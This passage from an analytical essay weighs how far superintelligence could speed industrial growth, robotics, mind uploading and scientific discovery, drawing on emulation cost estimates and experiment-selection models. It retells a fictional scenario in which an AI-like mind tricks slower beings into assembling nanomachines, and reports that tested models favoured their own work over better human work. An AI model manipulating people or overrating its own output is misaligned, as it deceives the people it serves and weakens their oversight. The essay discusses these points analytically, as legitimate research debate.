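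For the main figures, Binder assumes that a machine ages at the same rate however hard it works. If machines running day and night wore out in proportion to their use, growth would fall only slightly, from 79% a year to a little over 76%.

### Possible and likely

Even if an economy could double every year, people might not allow it or want it. One reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that governments in an arms race would find uses for any amount of output. Binder argues that a ban on the robots would be hard to keep, since a country that allowed them would soon have far more industry than one that didn't. That pressure is real, but countries do forgo profitable things for long periods. Many have restricted nuclear power and genetically modified crops while their neighbours used both.

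In a note on Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the forum writer Vasco Grilo thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but tells us very little about how likely one is. This is mostly right. The tables are good evidence that shortages of steel or machinery would not by themselves limit a fully automated economy to growth of a few per cent a year, but they contain no evidence about whether full automation will happen. Binder acknowledges this, saying that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but only because they expect automation to remain incomplete.

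*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, similarly concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. This is partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate or which physical bottlenecks would appear.

Even the optimistic figures are rather slow for a forecast about superintelligence. A yearly doubling would transform the world within a decade, but it would be too slow for a system that needed a thousand new factories within a month. The estimates in weeks apply only after somebody has developed the new panels and batteries and built the first plants to make them.

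### Robots in 2026

Control limits today's robots much more than hardware does. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but until recently engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery. These machines can do skilled work because a person controls them.

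Binder concludes that control is what robots lack, and gives the example of people who have lost a hand and can farm or weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. The example is persuasive and suggests that a sufficiently good mind could do a lot with a crude gripper, so robotics is one of the areas where more intelligence would substitute for better equipment.

AI is getting better at controlling robots, but its abilities are still limited. According to Binder, by August 2026 robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models could direct robot arms and fly drones. Engineers train the robots on recordings of people operating them remotely. These abilities are still far from what a robot would need to repair a furnace or install machinery in a half-built factory.

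Robot prices are already falling to the level Binder's model assumes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that could replace a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. No robot on sale can yet do such a worker's whole job.

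Robot production is small compared with what an automated economy would need. Factories worldwide install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, most of them fixed arms that repeat one task. Forethought reported that the number of robots worldwide had taken six years to double, and that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total by May 2025. In Binder's model, the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years of full automation. Reaching that number from 100,000 would take about eight doublings. People would also have to build the first robot factories.

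## Mind uploading

An automated economy could mass-produce the chips and microscopes that mind uploading would require, but somebody would still have to measure each brain individually, because every brain is different. In 2003, Bostrom listed uploading as another application of molecular nanotechnology. Researchers now expect to use microscopes instead, so uploading no longer depends on molecular machines.

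In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe mind uploading, technically called whole brain emulation, as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They suppose that nobody would need to understand how the whole brain produces thought. A complete list of its parts and connections would be enough, together with the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If they are right, uploading is mainly a problem of measurement.

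### Imitating a person and emulating one

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Let x(t) be the complete state of a brain at time t, I the input from its senses, and O its output to the muscles. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

where f is the rule that turns one state into the next, and g determines the behaviour that each state produces. A simulation only has to produce the same O. An emulation also has to follow the same f, though it may represent the states differently. No model could match the original for ever, because brains are noisy and tiny differences can grow. An emulation therefore only has to stay within the range of behaviour that one would expect from the original.

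*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating their brain with the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

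Greater intelligence would not let a program recover details of a mind that are missing from the records it has. Two people could write exactly the same diary even if one of them nearly drowned at the age of six and never wrote about it. Even a superintelligence could not tell from the diary which of them wrote it. Letters, photographs and friends' recollections would narrow the possibilities, but only for things that left some trace outside the brain.

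Written records also contain far less data than a model of a brain would. Someone who wrote 1,000 words a day for 60 years would leave about 22 million words, or roughly 130 megabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a fairly simple model of a human brain's neurons and connections would take up 8,000 terabytes, about 60 million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because human brains have much in common and a superintelligence could learn the common part from other people. But other people's brains don't contain this person's private memories. If someone died long ago and left only records, the most that any intelligence could produce is probably a very convincing imitation.

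An emulation could behave exactly as the original person would have and still leave two separate questions open: whether it is conscious, and whether it is the same person or a copy.

### Computing power

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three parts: recording the activity of living brains, mapping the structure of dead ones, and running a model built from both. In 2008 much of the uncertainty was about the computer needed to run the model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a human emulation would need at different levels of detail, and when a million dollars would buy enough processing power. The table gives some of their estimates. The earlier dates are based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later ones on the trend for ordinary computers. A spike is the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to send signals.

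| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2008 to 2023 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 to 2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 to 2087 |
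| Individual molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 to 2201 |

Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, does about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Two or three machines like it could run a model of the individual spikes in a human brain, but a model of the electrical state of each part of each neuron would take about 25,000. A model of individual molecules is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if the electrical level is detailed enough, but nobody knows yet whether it is.

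The most optimistic dates for mind uploading have already proved wrong. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that even a model of a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars rather than one million. The model would also run slowly, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data.

But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the longer report, identifies a shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier at present. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons, yet nobody has emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 300.

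### Recording a living brain

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how readily each one fires. Researchers set those values in a model using recordings of neurons in a living animal, then check the model against further recordings.

One way to record an animal's neurons is to give it a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active, and film the brain through a microscope. This can follow about a million neurons in a mouse at once, but it usually takes between 1 and 30 pictures a second, too few to catch every spike. Electrodes time each spike to within a thousandth of a second, but they pick up a few thousand neurons at most and damage the tissue they pass through.

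Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as covering the whole brain if it includes more than 90% of the neurons at once. By that standard, nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism in enough detail to distinguish single neurons and single spikes. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain of a zebrafish larva and about half of the worm's neurons, and most last only minutes or hours. The worm's neurons are particularly difficult to track because its soft body bends and twists as it crawls.

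Larger brains are much further from this goal. Schons's target is 200 measurements per neuron per second, or 14 billion a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second. The rate would have to rise 700-fold for a mouse and 860,000-fold for a human. Better cameras would not be enough, because most of a large brain lies too deep to image with a microscope.

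For this reason Zanichelli and colleagues do not expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. They propose to record small animals as completely as possible and learn how structure determines activity, so that researchers could infer the activity of a larger brain from its structure. This work has hardly begun, and the worm shows why it may be difficult. Researchers switched on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram predicted, because the neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

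### Mapping a dead one

To map a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished map of neurons and connections is called a connectome.

The first connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, took 15 years to map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or roughly $5 million in total. Recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so the total would remain high even if the cost per neuron fell sharply.

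| Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses $100 billion as a possible budget for mapping a human brain, or about $1.16 per neuron. It projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be much faster than the decline between 1986 and 2025, when the cost halved about once every five years. At that earlier rate, another hundredfold fall would take about 35 years.

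The $100 figure is also too low for mammals at present, because their neurons are larger and branch more. Schons reports that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, it expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. The project would take up to 17 years, and twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five of them.

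AI has since cut the cost of proofreading, the more expensive of these two parts. Google Research's PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognize real ones, rejects many of the errors that people once had to find. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower the Wellcome figures for proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as imaging.

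Imaging a brain depends on microscopes and tissue. A human brain has 2,000 to 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the speed and cost per unit of volume in the Wellcome estimate, imaging a human brain in ten years would take 20,000 to 30,000 electron microscopes and cost between $400 billion and $900 billion. A human map would therefore exceed a budget of $100 billion even if proofreading were free.

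Cheaper imaging will probably come from expansion microscopy. Researchers soak the tissue in a material like the absorbent in nappies, which makes the tissue swell to as much as twenty times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then show details that used to need an electron microscope. Dyes can also mark particular proteins, which helps identify each neuron's type. The non-profit E11 Bio uses this method to give every neuron its own combination of coloured labels, so tracing software is less likely to confuse it with its neighbours.

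Schons thinks these methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, estimates 10 to 15 years. Nobody has yet mapped more than a small part of a mouse brain. The largest mapped sample of human brain is about a cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

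### Worms and flies

The worm is the best evidence that a map is not an emulation, because researchers have had its connectome for forty years and still have no complete emulation. OpenWorm (begun in 2011) produced a model that can crawl, but its neurons receive no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm (2024) added that feedback. It combines 136 detailed neurons with a body of 96 muscles and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards an attractive chemical, but it leaves out more than half of the neurons and most of the worm's behavior. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model includes neuropeptides, chemical signals that the worm uses heavily.

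The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and its connectome is much newer. In a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar and let the signals spread through the complete wiring diagram. The model predicted fairly well which neurons respond during feeding and grooming, despite containing very little information about the neurons themselves. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron in the model has the same properties, and the strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant. This suggests that wiring alone can determine some simple reactions in a fly. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was silent and that the model can't fly, learn or court a mate.

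In March 2026 a San Francisco company called Eon Systems released a video of a model fly brain controlling a virtual body. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling it "a real uploaded animal". The company said that its virtual neurons matched the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy, according to Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?*.

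Many neuroscientists disagreed that Eon had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* collects their objections. Eon had joined existing models of the brain and the body, but had apparently not modelled the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, through which a real brain controls the legs. It also published no data at first. Even Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asked for agreed tests of success.

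Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group made a network based on a worm's connectome steer a virtual fly, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. According to the reviews of the group's paper, *The digital sphinx*, the network learned through training to produce lifelike movement despite its absurd biology. The paper shows that a convincing video, like a convincing diary entry, is poor evidence of emulation. It doesn't prove that Eon's model works in the same way, and Eon denies that its model was trained to imitate a fly. A better test would be to switch off the same neuron in the model and in real flies, and see whether their behaviour changes in the same way.

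A new map may make such tests easier. On 3 September 2026, a team from the Janelia research campus, Cambridge and Google published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. The map took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Within days, people had connected it to video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that in most of them, signals did not really travel from the senses through the brain to movement. For instance, the fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

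### Mice and humans

Simulating a brain the size of a mouse's is within reach of supercomputers, but nobody has the data to make the simulation accurate. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, and Japanese partners announced a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of the brain, on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has 26 billion synapses, 86 regions and almost ten million neurons, about a seventh of the number in a mouse brain, and it calculates how voltages change along each neuron's branches. No complete map of a mouse brain's wiring exists, so the team built the model's wiring from databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The model therefore does not represent any particular mouse.

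Researchers at Fudan University simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain in 2024. According to Schons, they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, though the scan was far too coarse to show single neurons. They also simplified the model by giving each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran on 14,000 chips and took about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity. It was a test of computing at that scale, and there is no reason to expect it to have the researcher's memories or knowledge.

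All these models also leave out most or all of the changes a brain undergoes as it learns. Synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours and days, and a model with fixed synapses could not form a lasting memory. These changes are especially hard to study because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so they can capture each brain only once.

### What a superintelligence could add

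There is a good case that greater intelligence would greatly speed up progress on mind uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so slow progress so far is weak evidence about how hard it is. The biggest savings have come from clever ideas, such as swelling brain tissue instead of building a sharper microscope, and a superintelligence would presumably have more of these ideas.

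A superintelligence might also discover that most of the biological detail is unnecessary. If a model of individual spikes were enough, emulating a human brain would take 10,000 times less computing power than a model that tracked the electrical state of each part of a neuron. People could also skip many of the measurements the more detailed model requires.

Inferring a neuron's activity from its structure looks like a promising task for AI too. It resembles the problem that AlphaFold solved, but AlphaFold had a large archive of known structures to learn from. For brains, the equivalent training data would be recordings of neural activity and maps of brain structure from the same animal, and only a few such datasets exist. For one of the most complete, researchers recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain, at a cost of more than $10 million.

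One experiment with worms suggests how much data a program might need to predict neural activity. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict a worm's neural activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 15 to 20 seconds. The results implied that predicting 180 steps ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A superintelligence would probably learn more from each worm, but it would still need some recordings.

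Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up proofreading, because chemistry and physics determine how long the work on tissue takes. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect emulations of the fruit fly and zebrafish larva in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Schons's optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

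A forum post sceptical about emulation estimates that even if AI could do all the thinking, and with about $10 billion to spend, a human emulation would take at least six months after the arrival of human-level AI, and more likely over a year. In its scenario, technicians or robots would cut the brain into about 1.2 million cubes a millimetre wide, and each cube would spend four or five days in gels, water and stains. About 16,000 microscopes could then photograph the cubes in a year. This assumes better optics than anyone has yet combined with the finest methods of expanding tissue. To learn how synapses change, researchers would also grow neurons in dishes, which take one to three months to mature. They would want to test the whole process on mice first.

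These rough guesses partly support both sides. If they are right, AI could reduce a few decades to a year or two, but not to a few days, and it would need thousands of machines and a supply of brains.

Mistakes would also be hard to correct, because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers later found that they should have stained for another protein, they could not scan the same person again. A superintelligence might avoid some of these mistakes by practising on animals and donated human brains. It would have to practise on many, because even genetically identical worms can differ in as many as half of their synaptic connections.

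The rules of learning are another likely source of error. The forum post points out that antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences can affect how people learn or feel. An emulation whose synapses changed in slightly the wrong way might begin as a good copy and gradually become someone else. To detect this, researchers would have to watch it for months and compare it with how the original would have developed, which nobody can observe once the original is dead. Animal tests would give some reassurance, but animals can't describe a change in their personality.

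Uploading a particular person requires measurements of that person's brain, which nobody can get by reasoning about other people's brains. A superintelligence could learn how neurons behave by studying thousands of animals and donors, and then build a working human mind that was not a copy of anyone. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic in this way, because researchers will combine data from many individuals.

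### Whether an AI would want emulations

Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that copyable brains could have immense economic effects. That was long before AI systems could do most office work. A company that wants cheap mental work can now use those systems, which is simpler than uploading brains.

The forum post argues that emulations would be much too expensive to compete. It estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 data-centre chips, mostly because of the memory needed to store its synapses. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run and would think at between one and five times human speed. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A superintelligence would presumably find ways to make emulations cheaper, but many of the same ideas could also make ordinary AI cheaper. It could also train a smaller neural network to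 imitate an emulation, but that network would again be a simulation and might fail in situations its training had not covered.

This argument seems right about labour. Unlike better chips or more factories, emulations would do little to help a superintelligence pursue most other goals, so there is less reason to expect that it would develop them early. People might still want emulations for reasons other than cheap labour, such as the backup copies and "digital immortality" that Sandberg and Bostrom mention. Someone who is dying may not care that an AI model could do the same work for less. If a superintelligence did develop uploading for such people, they would volunteer their brains for scanning, which would solve one of the practical problems with uploading.

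## Can reasoning replace experiments?

The answers to most scientific questions follow from general laws, many of which are already known. A superintelligence might be able to work out these answers instead of measuring them. If it could, it would need far fewer of the cell cultures, prototypes and microscope sessions that make new technologies slow to develop. However, reasoning alone cannot recover a person's private memories without a scan of that person's brain.

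### The case that it can

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in his 2008 short story "That Alien Message". On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that is clearly a signal. After seven weeks and about four million bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), the signal stops for ten years. Scientists spend the decade studying it and conclude that it is a picture of a world with more dimensions than ours. By the third picture, they understand a good deal about how objects move there.

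The senders turn out to be slower and less clever than the humans. The humans eventually get onto the senders' equivalent of the internet and trick a sender into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders, which is half a billion years for the humans. The humans in the story represent an AI, and the senders represent us.

The story rests on the mathematical point that one bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Thirty bits could therefore be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and even a small photograph contains millions of bits. People learn far less from their data than this limit allows. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

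*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, a short web page on the question, adds that finding the right hypothesis often takes nearly as much information as becoming confident in it. Suppose a billion hypotheses start out equally likely. It takes 30 bits of evidence to raise the right one to even odds, but only ten more to make it a thousand times more likely than all the others combined. Someone with enough evidence to think of the right theory may therefore need little more to trust it. General relativity, for example, explained existing observations before anyone tested its new predictions.

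The page also lists ways to save time on the experiments that remain. A superintelligence could run many of them at once, choose the route to a technology that needs the fewest, or replace some with simulations. People already know the laws of physics that govern most practical technologies, and a superintelligence could write better software for applying them. AlphaFold, which replaced many experiments on protein shapes, is evidence that this sometimes works.

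### What a falling apple can't show

A video can contain millions of bits and still lack the few needed to work out a law of physics. The blogger and computational physicist titotal gives the example of falling apples. According to Newton, all objects attract one another, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving in the same direction, not towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times as much force.

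Other explanations fit the video equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything. To reach Newton's explanation, the viewer has to suppose there is an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as massive as anything in the picture, and guess that gravity weakens with the square of the distance from that object's centre. Over a one-metre fall, gravity changes by only about one part in three million, which no webcam could detect. Once 20 frames have established how the apple accelerates, more frames would add little.

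In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room. His experiment used a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, so nobody would collect such data by accident. The apple picture that titotal shows readers is computer-generated. The software used to make it includes neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so even a perfect reasoner would find no evidence of either in the picture.

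titotal is right that the video could not establish either theory. Yudkowsky claimed something weaker, that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses under consideration, and this is less absurd than it sounds. Einstein began from the idea that gravity and steady acceleration are indistinguishable to someone in a closed room, which is the same ambiguity as the one about the spaceship. But a list of possible theories is of little use to someone who has to build a machine that works.

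This is a limit in principle, since no reasoner can find a quantity that leaves no trace in the data. But a superintelligence could read the laws of physics online, so the limit would rarely prevent it from learning them. The limit applies mainly to facts nobody has recorded, such as which impurities are in a particular piece of silicon.

### The cost of simulation

Quantum mechanics determines the properties of every ordinary material, but solving its equations exactly is hopeless even for table salt. The smallest unit of salt has 28 electrons, and it takes three coordinates to describe the position of each. Even if each coordinate could take only ten values, there would be 10<sup>84</sup> combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

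The table compares two of the approximations that physicists use instead. For 100 electrons, the rougher method is assumed to take one minute and the more accurate method 100 minutes. The rougher method's time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the more accurate method's time grows with the fourth power.

| Electrons | Rougher method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
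| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even the more accurate method can give wrong answers. Engineers who design solar cells and LEDs need to know a material's band gap, the range of energies its electrons can't have. The rougher method's result is often wrong by a factor of two, and the more accurate one's can still be off by 8% for a crystal as simple as diamond.

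These figures describe present practice, and nobody has shown that better approximations are impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, uses chess to illustrate the difference between exact and approximate solutions. Provably perfect play would require searching far too many positions for any computer, but programs that play imperfectly still beat every human. As with protein folding, we can infer little about what a superintelligence could do in practice from a proof that an exact calculation is too hard. A useful negative result would also have to prove that no good approximation exists, and theorists can do this for few problems. For many problems, we can learn how good an approximation can be only by finding one and running it.

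Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) explains that no program on an ordinary computer could predict the behaviour of some quantum systems, at least carefully engineered ones. If similar systems occur in nature, modelling them would take a quantum computer. A superintelligence could design one, but someone would have to build it.

### Chaos

Chaotic systems set another limit in principle on prediction, because tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about a thousand times its original size. The forecast is then good for ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would extend it to 20 days. A better mind with the old instruments could improve the forecasting model, but once the model was perfect, more intelligence would not extend the forecast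 further.

Brains may be chaotic too. AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape* points out that engineers design computer chips so that microscopic fluctuations can't change a 0 to a 1. Brains have no such protection, so small random events in a neuron could sometimes affect what a person does. If so, nobody could reliably predict one person's decisions far in advance, though their general habits would still be predictable.

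Chaos limits forecasting more than it limits engineering. A pilot can't predict every gust but can correct for each one, and an engineer can often choose parts that behave predictably. Chaos most threatens plans that depend on a long series of events going as expected, with no chance to observe and adjust.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. He argues that nobody could learn how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. He also says that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, a huge machine that smashes particles together. A superintelligence could simulate a cell at high speed, but Kelly says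 someone would still have to test the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace.

Missing data would also limit reasoning in principle, as Kelly argues, but it is hard to know in advance whether the data are missing. When Kelly presented an AI that could solve protein folding within hours as part of the fantasy, the Protein Data Bank already held enough structures to train an AI that predicts a protein's shape in minutes.

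Researchers can check a simulation of a slow process against old records, as DeepMind checked AlphaFold against protein structures that laboratories had already solved. They could test a theory of ageing on the medical histories of people who are already old. But old records can't show the effects of something new, such as a drug that nobody has taken before.

### Luuk's model

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a paper from November by a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tries to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery if every hypothesis needs a test. A researcher has a list of hypotheses, and a share r of them are useful. With probability b, which represents intelligence, the researcher picks the best one on the list. Otherwise the researcher picks at random. The chance of picking a useful hypothesis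 is therefore

b + (1 − b)r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful, so r = 0.1. A researcher with b = 0.9 picks a useful one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. For a researcher with b = 0.1, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The first researcher makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast as the second (0.91/0.19). If only one hypothesis in a hundred is useful, the ratio rises to 8.3. It cannot exceed 9 (0.9/0.1), because even the less intelligent researcher picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time.

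Luuk also simulated longer searches, in which researchers could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test takes one unit of time on a computer and 100 units in the physical world. In two of the six scenarios, ten important steps also need slow approval from someone else. The table gives the time needed to make every discovery the researcher can reach, averaged over 100 runs.

| Scenario | b = 0.1 | b = 0.9 | Perfect chooser (b = 1) | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
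|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The first two rows show what Luuk considers a dilemma for people who expect a sudden takeover. Adding useless hypotheses raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the less intelligent researcher wastes more time. The more intelligent one gets no faster. Intelligence gives a large advantage when the search is hard, but in the physical sciences a hard search usually involves slow tests.

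Approvals slow the more intelligent researcher by a larger factor. In the digital scenarios, they make the search take almost five times as long for the researcher with b = 0.9. They make it take 1.6 times as long for the one with b = 0.1, who was already losing most of the time to useless tests.

A perfect chooser took 902 units in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one, almost entirely because Luuk assumed that physical tests take a hundred times as long as digital ones. Researchers confirmed only about 9 to 12 hypotheses in a typical run, and nine physical tests at 100 units each take 900 units.

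### Better experiments

The limit of nine also depends on assumptions such as b = 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. Luuk also tried much lower values. With b = 0.0009, the limit rises to 1,000, and the largest speed-up in the simulations was 82. Nobody has measured b for real scientists, so we can't use the model to determine how far a superintelligence could outpace them.

A more serious problem is that Luuk's researchers can only choose which hypothesis to test next, not design a better test. Suppose that one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing the samples one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. But testing a mixture of blood from half the samples shows which half contains the virus, and that half can then be divided again. This finds the sample in about ten tests. The advantage grows with the number of samples and has no fixed limit. With a million samples, this method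 takes about 20 tests instead of 500,000.

Luuk replies that more informative experiments would help only by a constant factor, and that the perfect chooser already needs close to the fewest possible tests. But that minimum assumes each test can confirm only one hypothesis. It would be lower if one experiment could settle five questions at once.

A superintelligence could also run tests in parallel, which Luuk's researchers can't do. Parallel testing would cut the search from 900 units to 300 if nine discoveries formed three separate chains of three, but it wouldn't help if each discovery depended on the one before. Luuk points out that parallel tests don't make any single test faster, and that running many takes equipment and permission. A less intelligent researcher with more laboratories could do the same, so some of this speed-up would come from access rather than intelligence.

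The model also leaves out the reuse of old data and any knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Luuk defends this by arguing that a conclusion becomes knowledge only once an experiment confirms it, citing the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. But physicists had good reasons to expect the particle long before 2012. Someone building a machine can often act on a theory that is 90% likely to be right, though this becomes risky when a design depends on many such theories.

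Luuk assumes that reasoning can't replace experiments, so the simulations can't settle whether it can. They do support a narrower claim, that if a project needs a certain number of slow tests in sequence, choosing tests well can't shorten it below the time those tests take. The dispute is about how many tests real projects need, and the model contains no evidence on that.

### How well AI chooses experiments

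*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly by giving eight open-ended problems in AI research to AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding program ran the experiments. Each model's score depended on how much computing time its experiments needed to match the best expert on each problem.

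Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. If this continued for a year, the leading model would be about 37 times as efficient as the best experts. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which would make the model between 12 and about 300 times as efficient.

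Under Luuk's assumptions, a perfect chooser succeeds every time, so a lead of 2.3 means that the best experts chose well at most 43% of the time. A lead of 37 would mean that they chose well less than 3% of the time, which is hard to believe of the best of 24 experts. If the lead grows that large, AI will almost certainly be designing better experiments, not just choosing better from the same list.

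Models do worse when they also have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that a human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

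In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A scientist with these habits could choose the wrong question to study, even if their experiments were efficient.

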